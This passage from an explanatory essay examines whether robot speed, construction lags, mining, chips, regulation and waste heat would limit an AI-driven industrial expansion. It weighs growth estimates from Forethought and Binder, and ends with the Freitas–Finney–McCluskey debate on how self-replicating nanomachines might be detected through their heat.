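Success rates on harder tasks vary widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the new model's gains over its baseline: from 0% to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, on an Apollo robot, succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. Both movements are slow and need little force, so motor strength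 is unlikely to explain the difference. Screwing a bulb in probably fails more often because the robot first has to line up the thread.

General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent, but how well they do it depends heavily on how they are connected to the robot. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained. Newer models were substantially better at adjusting their strategies, but even they could not control a humanoid without such a controller. A language model that is too slow to balance a robot can therefore still direct it, as long as a faster controller handles the balancing.

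### How much speed the hardware has left

Machines built for one job are far faster than any of these robots. ABB's assembly arms move a part 300 mm in about a third of a second. Delta robots, which have light arms driven by motors on a fixed frame, commonly pick more than 100 sweets or biscuits a minute from a conveyor belt. Circuit-board assembly machines use several heads at once to place tens of thousands of components an hour.

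These machines are fast because of their surroundings as well as their motors. The parts are light and nearly identical, they arrive in known positions, and a suction cup can often pick them up without careful alignment. A general-purpose arm that clears mixed rubbish from a table has none of these advantages.

Moon and colleagues' rubbish test gives a rough idea of how much of the difference is due to control. Their ordinary policy placed 444 items an hour, or one every 8.1 s, while the retimed policy placed one every 4.5 s. By a rough estimate, the same arm could place one every 2.7 s near its limits if each item lay 0.4 m from the bin and the hand worked 0.5 m from the base joint. Each trip would then be a turn of 0.8 radians, which takes 0.57 s at a top speed of 2.62 rad/s and an acceleration of 10 rad/s², the rate at which the researchers' software brakes the joints when a plan runs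 out. The estimate includes two trips per item, one to reach it and one to carry it, and the roughly 1.5 s per cycle that the gripper in Sundaralingam and colleagues' tests needed.

An ABB assembly arm would need about 0.7 s to make two 300 mm moves, not counting the time its gripper takes. This is close to the pace of a delta robot.

| Machine and control | Time per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
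| Franka arm, ordinary policy | 8.1 s | 444 |
| Franka arm, retimed policy | 4.5 s | 809 |
| Franka arm near its limits (estimate) | 2.7 s | about 1,350 |
| Purpose-built machine with known parts (estimate) | 0.7 s | about 5,000 |

On these figures, better control could make the existing arm about three times as fast, and Moon and colleagues have already achieved a 1.8-fold speedup. A further speedup of nearly four times would take different hardware and a tidier workplace. Better AI could close almost three quarters of the gap in time per item between the ordinary policy and the purpose-built machine, but only about a fifth of the gap in items per hour, because each second saved adds more output when the time per item is already short.

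The estimate leaves out regrasping, settling time and the chance that something might slip, so a real arm would be somewhat slower than estimated. Safety rules can also keep a robot well below its mechanical limits when people work nearby. Moon and colleagues' method cannot reach those limits by itself because it only transfers speeds that a person has demonstrated. Exceeding those speeds would require a method that finds faster movements by trial and error or by calculation, as Sundaralingam and colleagues' planner does.

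In this example, a faster gripper would save more time than faster arm motors. A gripper that opened and closed in a total of 0.5 s would cut the estimate from 2.7 s to about 1.6 s, which is five times as fast as the ordinary policy. Doubling the joints' top speed and acceleration while keeping the slow gripper would save only about a third of a second.

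## Would slow machines slow an industrial expansion?

Slow robot arms can match the output of a faster machine if there are enough of them. By the estimates in the previous section, a purpose-built machine places about 5,000 items an hour, while Moon and colleagues' laboratory arm placed 444 with its ordinary policy. Twelve of those arms working at that speed would do the work of the faster machine, though they would take up more floor space and cost more to build.

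Slow machines mostly make physical expansion more expensive. How much the extra cost slows growth depends on their share of all equipment and on how long it takes to build more of them.

### What extra machines cannot shorten

Extra machines don't help when one step has to wait for another. A builder cannot put walls on a foundation until the concrete has set, and a second concrete mixer does not make it set sooner. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, collected typical process times for *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts on how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Steel takes about three days to make, precast concrete two weeks to cure, and an advanced computer chip about 90 days to produce. Refining copper takes about a week, according to the fourth post, because refiners keep the electric current low to stop the metal growing in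 spikes.

Waits like these do not limit output per day. If each wafer (the silicon disc that carries the chips) takes 90 days, a chip plant that starts 1,000 wafers a day also finishes 1,000 a day once it is full, with 90,000 in progress. The plant has to maintain this unfinished stock, which is a greater burden in a growing economy. It used the inputs for today's chips 90 days ago, when the economy was smaller, so they took up a larger share of it. If the economy doubles every *T* days and a process takes *w* days, that share is 2^(*w*/*T*) times what the same inputs would take up today. The table assumes that all the inputs go in at the start.

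| Process | Typical time | Added burden if the economy doubles yearly | Added burden if it doubles monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaking | 3 days | 0.6% | 7% |
| Copper refining | 7 days | 1.3% | 18% |
| Curing precast concrete | 14 days | 2.7% | 38% |
| Making an advanced chip | 90 days | 19% | 700% |

These waits would be a minor problem if industry doubled every year, but if it doubled every month, they would make chips effectively eight times as expensive.

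New factories also take time to start producing. Furnace linings must cure, catalysts must be conditioned, and a chip plant must be adjusted before most of its chips work. The *construction lag* is the time between committing resources to a machine or factory and its first output. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder's first post points out that the average lag is only about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials just before the end.

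### A small growth model

Suppose each unit of equipment makes *k* units of new equipment a year, new equipment starts work after a lag of *L* years, and a fraction *d* of all equipment wears out each year. If all output goes into more equipment, the stock grows at a rate *g* that satisfies

*g* = *k* exp(−*gL*) − *d*.

The exponential appears because the equipment that starts work today was produced by the smaller stock that existed *L* years ago. The doubling time is 0.69/*g*. The inputs below are illustrative.

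With *k* = 1 and no wear, the stock doubles in 0.69 years with no lag, 1.22 years with a one-year lag, and 1.63 years with a two-year lag. Doubling can take less time than the lag because builders can start on new factories before the previous ones are finished.

Suppose that machines limited by motion make up 30% of all equipment by value, and that they slow to half speed. The economy needs twice as many of them, so the equipment needed per unit of output rises from 1 to 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3, and *k* falls to 1/1.3, or 0.77. If these machines instead became infinitely fast, the economy would need almost none of them, and *k* would rise to 1/0.7, or 1.43.

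| Construction lag | Doubling time at half speed | At normal speed | At unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 years | 0.69 years | 0.49 years |
| 1 year | 1.45 years | 1.22 years | 0.98 years |
| 2 years | 1.88 years | 1.63 years | 1.35 years |

Halving the machines' speed lengthens the doubling time by 30% without a lag, by 19% with a one-year lag and by 16% with a two-year lag. The increase is smaller with a lag because the same wait forgoes less growth when growth is slower. Slow machines might also take longer to build factories. If that lengthens the lag by 30% too, the doubling time rises by exactly 30%, whatever the lag was before. Removing every limit on motion would shorten the doubling time by 17% to 30%, whereas adding a one-year lag where there was none lengthens it by 76%.

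The 30% share is probably high. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder calculates, machinery makes up 17.1% of output, motor vehicles 6.2% and robots 1.4%, about a quarter in all. These are shares of output rather than of equipment, and plenty of machinery, such as pumps and compressors, isn't limited by how fast an arm can move. A larger share would make speed matter more. If all equipment were limited by motion, halving its speed would double the doubling time when there is no lag.

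Running machines harder is an alternative to building more of them, but it wears them out faster. Driving each move 22% faster would cut the mean life of the gear in the wear section from four years to about one. If 30% of equipment is limited by motion and runs this much faster, with a one-year lag, doubling takes less time only if the gears are a small part of the machine. If they make up a tenth of its value and are the only part that wears out, doubling takes 1.21 years instead of 1.23. If the whole machine has to be replaced each time, doubling takes 1.62 years instead of 1.33.

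### Forethought's estimate

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a rough research note by Davidson and Hadshar called *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It describes an expansion that starts before there are many robots, with AI first directing human workers. If AI made each worker about twice as productive, tripled firms' productivity through better management, and doubled the number of people in manual jobs, physical output could rise about tenfold. Robots that can build more robots would then take over the physical work.

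Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly the stock of robots would double at first. One starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. (Forethought's note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since the official data in Binder's first post put all private equipment and structures in the US at about $27 trillion.) The ratio of the two is about 2, so Forethought concludes that factories could reproduce themselves in about two years. It then shortens this to a year or less, arguing that highly capable AI management could make the equipment two to four times as productive.

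The error in the units does not affect the ratio, but the simple division leaves out compounding, because new factories can start building more factories before the first two years end. In the growth model above, *k* is 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.4 years with no lag and 2.0 years with a one-year lag. The rough answer is therefore about right if construction times are ordinary and AI management brings no gain.

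The other method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years, because robots on that scale would need new factories, and building them quickly is expensive. It then lowers the estimate to a year or less to account for cheaper mental labour.

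This estimate explicitly assumes a pace for the robot, and the assumption is generous. A robot that worked day and night at half the average worker's pace would produce a quarter as much as the estimate assumes, and would take 20 months to pay for itself before any allowance for new factories. The note closes with a less confident estimate for the real world, in which the first doublings take a few years.

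Payback time is not a strict limit on growth either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that outside investors would pay for new robots long before the existing ones had earned back their cost. The number of robots could then grow as fast as factories could build them, until the market was saturated.

Growth would also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Based on the history of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. It suggests that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, by analogy with how fast small animals multiply. This second estimate is far less secure than the first, because a fruit fly shows that a small machine with a brain can copy itself in days, but not that such a machine could rebuild an industrial economy.

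### Binder's estimate

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, starts from a government record of what every American industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these *input-output tables* in the 1930s. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the electricity, ore and machining behind each dollar of aluminium. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. The article uses the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries. (The technical posts use 398, because they keep only the categories that appear as both a product and an industry.)

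The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth that such a system can sustain. In his model, every industry grows at the same rate, and all output either replaces worn-out equipment or adds to the stock. The method finds the mix of industries that maximizes this shared rate. An economy growing this way makes a lot of machinery and metal but few consumer goods.

Binder's first post assumes that robots and computers can replace all workers but that nothing else about production improves, then adds one cost at a time. The table converts the post's growth rates into doubling times. "Round-the-clock" plants still stop for maintenance, tool changes and cooling, while "non-stop" plants never do.

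| Costs included | Round-the-clock plants | Non-stop plants |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 years | 0.50 years |
| Robots and computers | 0.88 years | 0.55 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.99 years | 0.58 years |
| Construction and delivery lags | 1.2 years | 0.73 years |
| Consumption by people | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The last row depends on how much people choose to consume, which can't be determined from a table of industrial purchases. In the row above it, lags average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Longer lags slow growth but don't stop it. With average lags of two years for buildings and three months for equipment, and without the extra mining and energy costs, doubling takes about 1.5 years.

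Today's economy could not grow at these rates immediately because it makes too little machinery and metal. Binder's second post models the change industry by industry, holding people's consumption at its present level. Energy supply is the slowest essential industry to expand. With round-the-clock plants and lags of a few months, it takes about four years to double and roughly another two to double again. If the economy invests only 30% of its output and the lag is a full year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

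A yearly doubling therefore describes an automated economy that has already reorganised itself, so it is a poor guide to the first few years. In the same model, the robot population passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Based on the supply of robot parts, the research group Epoch AI thought factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose sharply.

### Where the limits on motion are hidden

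Neither estimate has a separate term for how fast a machine can safely move, but Binder's data already reflect these limits. The rolling mills and cranes in the 2017 records ran at speeds that their controllers, motors and bearings could sustain, and the value of equipment used to produce each dollar of output reflects those speeds. The records of when firms scrapped their machines reflect wear at the same speeds. Lowering Binder's growth rate to account for how slow existing machines are would therefore count the same limits twice.

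Robots that replace people are the exception, since the 2017 economy had hardly any. Binder's first post assumes that a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees by working at a human pace almost without a break. If robots turn out to be slower, the same work takes more of them, which has the same effect as a higher price per robot.

Binder tested a case in which robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work needs ten times as much computing. For round-the-clock plants without lags, the doubling time rises from 0.88 to 1.5 years. Binder says that a tenfold rise in these costs would not affect growth significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a 42% fall in the growth rate. Still, robots ten times slower than people would lengthen the doubling time by about 70% at most, and by less if the amount of computing per job stayed the same. Halving the speed of every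 robot would lengthen it by no more than about 7%, because robots and computers together account for only about 7% of the 0.88 years.

Stops for maintenance, cooling and new tools matter more than that. In the fourth row of the table above, plants that never stop double in 0.73 years instead of 1.2. Robots that change tools and service machines quickly could remove some of this downtime, but not all of it. Harder use would also wear equipment out faster, which the table leaves out because the official figures depreciate machines by age. Binder estimates that if wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate before other costs would fall from 0.85 to about 0.83 a year for round-the-clock plants and from 1.38 to about 1.29 for non-stop ones. These corrections suit machines that work longer hours better than ones that move faster, because wear often rises much faster than output when machines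 speed up.

Slower methods can support faster growth. In the third post, Binder applied the same calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and found that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Industry had replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the equipment needed per tonne of steel. If robots make labour almost free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery can be the better investment. Binder calculates that mixing older and newer methods, leaving out offices and driver's cabs, and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would give doubling times of four to eight months without any new technology. Most of these changes reduce the equipment needed, and none requires robot arms to move faster.

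### Mines, chips and hands

A common objection to rapid growth is that a new mine can take well over a decade to go from discovery to production. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect on growth. The delay can be treated as a cost increase, since a mine that takes three years to build effectively costs eight times as much if the economy doubles every year. According to Binder's first post, growth would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, but it would fall to 0.41 if oil and gas wells needed ten times as much.

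The reply is therefore convincing for building metal mines but much weaker for oil. It also assumes that there are known deposits to dig. If finding and opening a new deposit took ten years, the same arithmetic would give a factor of about 1,000, and miners would have to use poorer ore at existing sites. Replacing oil and gas with solar or nuclear power avoids drilling more wells, but Binder's figures for such an economy give doubling times of about a year and a half, before counting any lags.

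Chips may be harder to scale up than metals. A commenter on the first post argued that advanced chip-making was a likely bottleneck because it is very complex and might not grow faster with more money. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that increasing the industry's production can make up for longer lead times, but said the question needed a closer look. The objection has some force because the input-output method assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the output, which may not hold for an industry with only a few suppliers of the machines that are hardest to make.

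Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* makes the argument closest to control engineering. Electric actuators are heavy for the torque they produce, react slowly, have high inertia and turn much of their power into heat. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while one commercial robot hand has 94 touch sensors. Improving the hardware takes physical trials, because simulation is a poor substitute for a month of hard use.

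Binder replies that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines for decades, from handling radioactive material to surgery, so robots have mainly lacked a capable controller. Factories could also redesign their work so that it no longer needs hands. But remote control was worth the cost only where a person could not be present. These uses show that the hardware can do the work, but not that it can do it cheaply, and a growth estimate depends on cost.

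In 杨's article, a current robot hand costs about 150,000 yuan and lasts two months in industrial use. At that rate, a robot with two hands would wear out roughly $270,000 worth of them a year, while Binder values the robot's labour at about $260,000. Unless factories can use simple grippers or much more durable hands, wear could therefore undermine these estimates far more than slow movement would.

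### Rules, habits and missing tasks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations change how they work, and that safety rules slow it further where mistakes are costly. Binder accepts that this could delay the start of an expansion by a few years, but doesn't think it would lower the growth rate. In Binder's view, robots would fit into existing jobs much as newly hired workers do, and if one country banned them, others would gain by allowing them.

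Binder's second post supports part of this reply with a simple model in which investors set aside a fixed share of national output to start an automated sector. The economy doubles in about five years if they set aside 13% of output, and in about twelve years if they set aside only 0.1%. A small group of early adopters could therefore make up for everyone else's reluctance, provided they could buy what they needed and nobody stopped them.

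Rules can slow an expansion as well as delay its start. If a government issued a fixed number of factory permits a year and capped the size of each factory, industry would grow by a constant amount each year instead of doubling. The fastest scenarios in Binder's third post assume that regulation causes no delay, so their figures don't include the effect of such limits. The tables also don't cover the political question of whether rival states could agree to them.

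Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues more generally in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that processes in the outside world, such as experiments on cells, materials and hardware, take time that intelligence cannot always remove. This mainly affects growth that depends on new inventions. Binder's yearly doubling uses existing production methods, but it also requires sufficiently capable robots, which have yet to be invented and need the kind of trials that Inference Magazine describes.

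Many economists doubt that automation will be complete enough for such an expansion to start. Jones and Tonetti built a model of automation based on historical data and found that growth accelerates, but slowly. In the model, output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The acceleration is slow mainly because of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else until machines can do them too.

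*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds a similar drag in physical work. The paradox is that movements people find easy, such as grasping a cup, are hard for computers. The model therefore assumes that physical tasks take far more computing to automate than mental ones. Until enough computing is available, output depends on human physical labour for a share *β*. If the supply and productivity of that labour stay fixed, output grows only (1 − *β*) times as fast as computing. For example, if *β* is one half and computing grows 20% a year, output grows 10% a year. In the paper's numerical example, human labour keeps a share of income for decades but has lost it by year 100. The length of this transition depends heavily on how fast computing grows. The example uses about 22% a year, whereas Forethought estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years,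 so computing would grow 41% a year even if spending stayed constant.

Binder responds to the problem of weak links by arguing that people freed from other work can do the tasks that machines cannot. If people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers. That is more than four doublings, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. Twentyfold is an upper limit, because it assumes that the freed workers are willing, trained and in the right place.

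The gap between 4% by 2040 and a doubling every year comes mostly from different assumptions about automation. Jones and Tonetti let machines take over tasks gradually, as they have in the past, while Binder asks what happens once machines can do all the tasks that industry needs. Neither result depends on how fast a robot arm can move. Limits on motion would support the slower forecast only if they made some essential task impossible for machines at any price, because more machines can share a slow task.

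### Why waiting matters more as growth speeds up

Construction lags slow growth only slightly when the economy doubles every year or two, but they become the main limit as machines become more productive. Suppose, again for illustration, that the lag is three months and that advanced equipment makes 100 times its own value in new equipment each year. The stock of equipment would then double in 27 days, compared with 2.5 days if there were no lag. Making the equipment twice as productive would shorten the doubling time only to 22 days.

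Binder's fourth post finds the same pattern in energy supply. It sketches a solar power system of thin plastic panels that last one year, using some technology that nobody yet makes at scale. With today's manufacturing energy, and with factories and lags included, the system could double in 9 to 23 days. Processing the materials takes only a day or two on average, so a few days of transport or storage at each link of the supply chain would matter more. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder leaves open whether they could keep up.

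A minimum time per generation also keeps growth from accelerating indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) works this out for AI systems that design their successors. The growth rate rises while each generation arrives sooner than the last. Once the time between generations stops shrinking, growth becomes a steady exponential, which may still be very fast. The same reasoning applies to factories that build factories. Their generation time cannot fall below the time it takes to cure, cool, refine, ship and test the parts. More robots do not shorten waits set by chemistry or heat flow, but smaller parts can, because heat and materials have less distance to travel through them.

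## Microscopic machines: fast, but hot

Making a machine smaller shortens most of the delays described so far. The extreme case is a machine no bigger than a bacterium that copies itself in minutes. No such machine exists, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could build one. Forethought nevertheless expects machines on this scale to be the last and fastest stage of an industrial expansion. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), an early attempt to calculate their limits, concludes that waste heat would both slow such machines down and make them detectable.

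### Why small things are fast

A small arm can make more movements per second because each one covers less distance. The engineer Eric Drexler has designed machines, on paper only, that would build things molecule by molecule. The tip of his molecular arm would travel at 1 cm/s, a thirtieth of the peak speed of Moon and colleagues' simulated robot. But each movement would cover only about 10 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), so the arm could make a million movements a second.

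Small parts also vibrate faster and settle sooner. Shrinking an arm tenfold in every dimension, with the same material, reduces its mass by a factor of 1,000 but its stiffness only by a factor of 10. Its natural frequency depends on the square root of stiffness divided by mass, so it rises tenfold. A 1 m arm that vibrates five times a second would vibrate five million times a second if shrunk to a thousandth of a millimetre. With the same damping ratio, it would settle in a millionth of the time.

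A tiny machine cools easily because it has a lot of surface for its volume, but it also uses a lot of power for its volume. Freitas gives a typical range of 10⁵ to 10⁹ W per cubic metre for designs like Drexler's, compared with 10² to 10⁶ for living things. One such machine would barely warm its surroundings, but a large mass of them would do so noticeably.

### Bacteria, flies and rats

Small living things reproduce faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, collected the replication times of 126 species and fitted the formula

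*t* = 1.78 × 10⁷ *M*^(1/4),

where *t* is the replication time in seconds and *M* is the mass in kilograms. A creature 10,000 times lighter than another therefore reproduces about ten times as fast. The table compares the formula, using typical masses, with the figures that Freitas gives for bacteria and Forethought for animals.

| Organism | Mass | Time from the formula | Observed in good conditions |
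|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 10⁻¹⁵ kg | 53 minutes | 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest species |
| Fruit fly | 1 mg | 6.5 days | 7 days from egg to adult; numbers can double in days |
| Rat | 0.3 kg | 5 months | Numbers can double in about 6 weeks |

Bacteria show that a microscopic system can build a complete copy of itself in a quarter of an hour, at moderate temperatures and from simple chemicals. But the fastest ones need the right food, temperature and acidity, and they cannot build a robot arm or a computer chip. They also cannot keep up their fastest pace for long. If a single bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh all life on Earth after 34 hours. The roughly 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria now alive do not sustain that rate.

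Freitas and Merkle write that machines can keep doubling in number only if they have plentiful materials and energy, somewhere for waste to go, and room to spread, and if few of them stop working. Otherwise, growth slows. Machines spreading across a flat surface, for example, can soon reproduce only at the edge of the occupied area, so their number grows with the square of time.

Fruit flies have brains, so they are a better model than bacteria for machines that have to sense and decide, but Forethought notes that nobody can program a fly like a computer. Flies also eat food that already contains many of the molecules they need, whereas an industry has to start from ore. Rats are stronger and cleverer than flies, but their populations take weeks rather than days to double, which shows that a larger, more complex body can slow growth. Rats also have the same two shortcomings as a model for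 industry.

Machines may not follow the biological formula. Freitas and Merkle expect a machine design's replication time to be proportional to its length, and so to the cube root of its mass, because a smaller machine's arms would move at the same speed over shorter distances. The two rules give very different results over a large change of scale. In the early 1980s NASA outlined a 100-tonne lunar factory that would copy itself in a year. If engineers could shrink it a millionfold in every dimension, it would copy itself in 31 seconds under the cube-root rule and 17 minutes under the biological rule. But a wire a tenth of a millimetre thick would then be about one atom wide, so neither rule can hold for an exact miniature.

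Freitas and Merkle say the scaling laws for machines still need proper study. They think molecular machines could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as living things of the same size, but would use more power. Yet their design for a molecular assembler would take at least 1,000 times as long to copy itself as the biological formula predicts.

### The 100-second minimum

Freitas's 2000 paper examines the "grey goo" scenario, a worst case that Drexler raised in 1986 in which self-copying machines feed on living matter and spread across the planet. Freitas wrote the paper while working at Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company.

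The paper first estimates how fast such a machine could copy itself. Drexler had calculated that a general-purpose molecular factory could make its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Freitas assumes that a machine built only to copy itself could be simpler, and estimates that it would need at least 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's arms and a small computer. If every movement placed one atom, two arms each making a million movements a second would take 35 seconds. Freitas puts the minimum at about 100 seconds. The biological formula gives about 640 seconds for a machine of that mass.

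Moving the arms 100 times faster might bring the time down to one second, but Freitas thinks this is probably unachievable. The machine would heat up, and heat makes molecules shake. A force sensor 10 nm across would misread a force of 10 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 16% of the time at about 730 °C.

If each machine could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing else limited growth, the descendants of one machine would use up all the carbon in living things in two to three hours. The rest of the paper is about what else would limit growth.

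### Distance, elements and energy

Machines this small could travel no faster than the wind, which averages about 10 m/s, so they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting place. If growth began in many places at once, the time would fall with the square root of the number of starting places, so Freitas does not regard distance as a firm limit.

Scarce elements would slow copying more reliably. Sulphur makes up 4% to 8% of the designs that Freitas examined, but only 0.2% of the human body. A machine that had to collect sulphur from living matter would therefore take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself, so a copy that would otherwise take 100 seconds could take up to 68 minutes. Nitrogen, phosphorus and fluorine could also run short. A design that needed less of the scarce elements would avoid much of the delay.

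Energy is plentiful at first. Plants on land store about ten times as much energy per square metre as the sun delivers on a clear day. But diamond-like materials store more energy than the living matter they would be made from, so Freitas doubts that the machines could convert all the carbon using chemical energy alone.

### The heat limit

Freitas considers waste heat the most restrictive limit. A warm planet loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. For the Earth, Freitas uses

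radiated power = 2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ watts,

where *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). Sunlight supplies 1.75 × 10¹⁷ W, which this simple model balances at 281 K, or 8 °C. At 285 K, 4 °C warmer, the planet can radiate about 10¹⁶ W more. That is the heat the machines could give off without warming the Earth further, and it is about 1,000 times the power that humanity used in 2000.

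Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would release about 100 million joules of heat unless the designers made efficiency a priority. At that rate, a heat limit of 10¹⁶ W allows the machines to build 100,000 tonnes of new machines a second. Once they reach this limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before because it requires twice as much building.

The table gives Freitas's figures for the final doubling at different temperatures and levels of efficiency.

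| Average surface temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | about 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas concludes that fast growth would give off enough heat to be detected at once, and that growth adding only about 4 °C would take about 20 months, long enough to organise a defence. Growth too slow to show up as heat would take many years, and people could find the machines by sampling soil, water and air. Freitas recommends using satellites to monitor the Earth's surface continuously in infrared.

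The 20 months that Freitas gives for converting everything cover only the last doubling. By the paper's own rule, the whole heat-limited phase would last about twice as long, or 40 months.

The other correction is larger and shortens the time instead. Drexler's 100 MJ applies to each kilogram of finished machine, but Freitas multiplies it by the mass of all living matter, less than a quarter of which is carbon that could become machines. The resulting heat is five times what burning the entire biosphere would release. If we count only the 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon, the whole heat-limited phase would last about four and a half months, which would still give people a long warning if they noticed at the start.

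Waste heat also limits ordinary industry, but only after a great deal of growth. Forethought estimates that the Earth could support 10¹⁴ humanoid robots using 100 W each, or 10¹⁶ W in total, which equals Freitas's allowance for 4 °C of warming. Humanity's energy use in 2000 would have to double ten times to reach that level, so heat would barely slow the early years of an expansion. If the robots ran on solar power, much of their heat would come from sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway.

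### The replies

The programmer Hal Finney replied within weeks on an internet mailing list. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) argued that the 20-month case makes little sense because it assumes that the machines hold back to stay hidden until they have consumed everything, and people would obviously notice long before then. In a more plausible case from the paper, the temperature reaches 27 °C and the heat-limited phase lasts seven months.

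Finney pointed out that even this figure depends on the assumption of 100 MJ/kg. Plants release only about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought 0.1 MJ/kg might be possible in theory. At 10 MJ/kg, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Freitas had anticipated this objection, arguing that early designs would probably be inefficient and that nobody knew how to design a machine that reached 0.1 MJ/kg.

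The next day Finney raised a more serious problem. In *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), Finney supposed that growth began in a very large number of places at once, so that no single spot became noticeably hot. If the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds, they would not warm the planet by 4 °C until they had converted about 0.0001% of living matter. Finney calculated that they would then need only six or seven more doublings, a matter of minutes, to give off enough heat to bring the surface to boiling point. Without Finney's rounding, the figure is between five and six doublings, or about nine minutes.

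Finney assumes that the temperature follows the heat output immediately. By Freitas's figures, warming all living matter by 1 °C takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ J. When the machines' output reached the boiling level, they would have released only enough heat to warm living matter by about 3 °C, and heating it to 100 °C would take over an hour more. Living things would therefore survive longer than Finney suggests, but the rise in temperature would also reveal the machines later.

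Freitas's paper describes a similar example, in which people would notice airborne, sunlight-powered machines because the sky grew darker. Instruments could detect a 1% dimming, but complete darkness would follow only three and a half hours later. Freitas adds that better particle counters might detect the machines at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. At the assumed rate of growth, that would give about 14 hours' warning.

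Freitas calculates the heat from converting living matter completely, but Peter McCluskey (2000) objected in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* that machines could kill it without converting most of it. If they turned only a tenth of what they destroyed into new machines, the destruction could spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. He therefore thinks the limit should depend on the least energy needed to do the damage, which nobody had calculated.

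Both critics also object that detecting a threat is different from stopping it. McCluskey gives AIDS, wildfires and military invasions as examples of dangers that did great harm despite early detection. Finney notes that one of Freitas's proposed defences would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. That would take far more advanced technology than the machines the defence was meant to stop.

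### What the disagreement depends on

Freitas's heat limit is sound as a limit on total output, because any machine that releases energy has to get rid of the heat, and a planet can radiate only so much at a given temperature. Better software can reduce the heat per kilogram, but it cannot increase the amount the planet can radiate at that temperature.

The limit is much less useful for estimating how much warning people would get, because that depends mainly on the replication time, which is also the least certain number in the paper. Finney's last five or six doublings take about nine minutes at 100 seconds each. If a shortage of sulphur stretched each doubling to 68 minutes, they would take about six hours, and if each took a day, they would take more than five days.

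A better thermometer would help far more against slow growth than against fast growth. If monitors could detect 0.4 °C of warming instead of 4 °C, machines would have to grow about a tenth as fast to stay below the threshold. But machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds would trigger the alarm only five or six minutes earlier.

Freitas's claim that fast machines would be easy to detect is strongest when growth is concentrated in a few places, because this would create hot spots. Spread evenly over the Earth, the heat that causes 4 °C of warming is only 20 W per square metre, much less than the difference in sunlight between a clear and a cloudy afternoon. Finney's objection therefore succeeds if growth is both fast and widespread. In that case, direct sampling would have to detect the machines before their heat became noticeable.

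McCluskey's objection applies however the machines are distributed. Serious harm could come long before the end of the four and a half months, so even the slow cases may leave much less time to respond than that.

### Could anyone build one?

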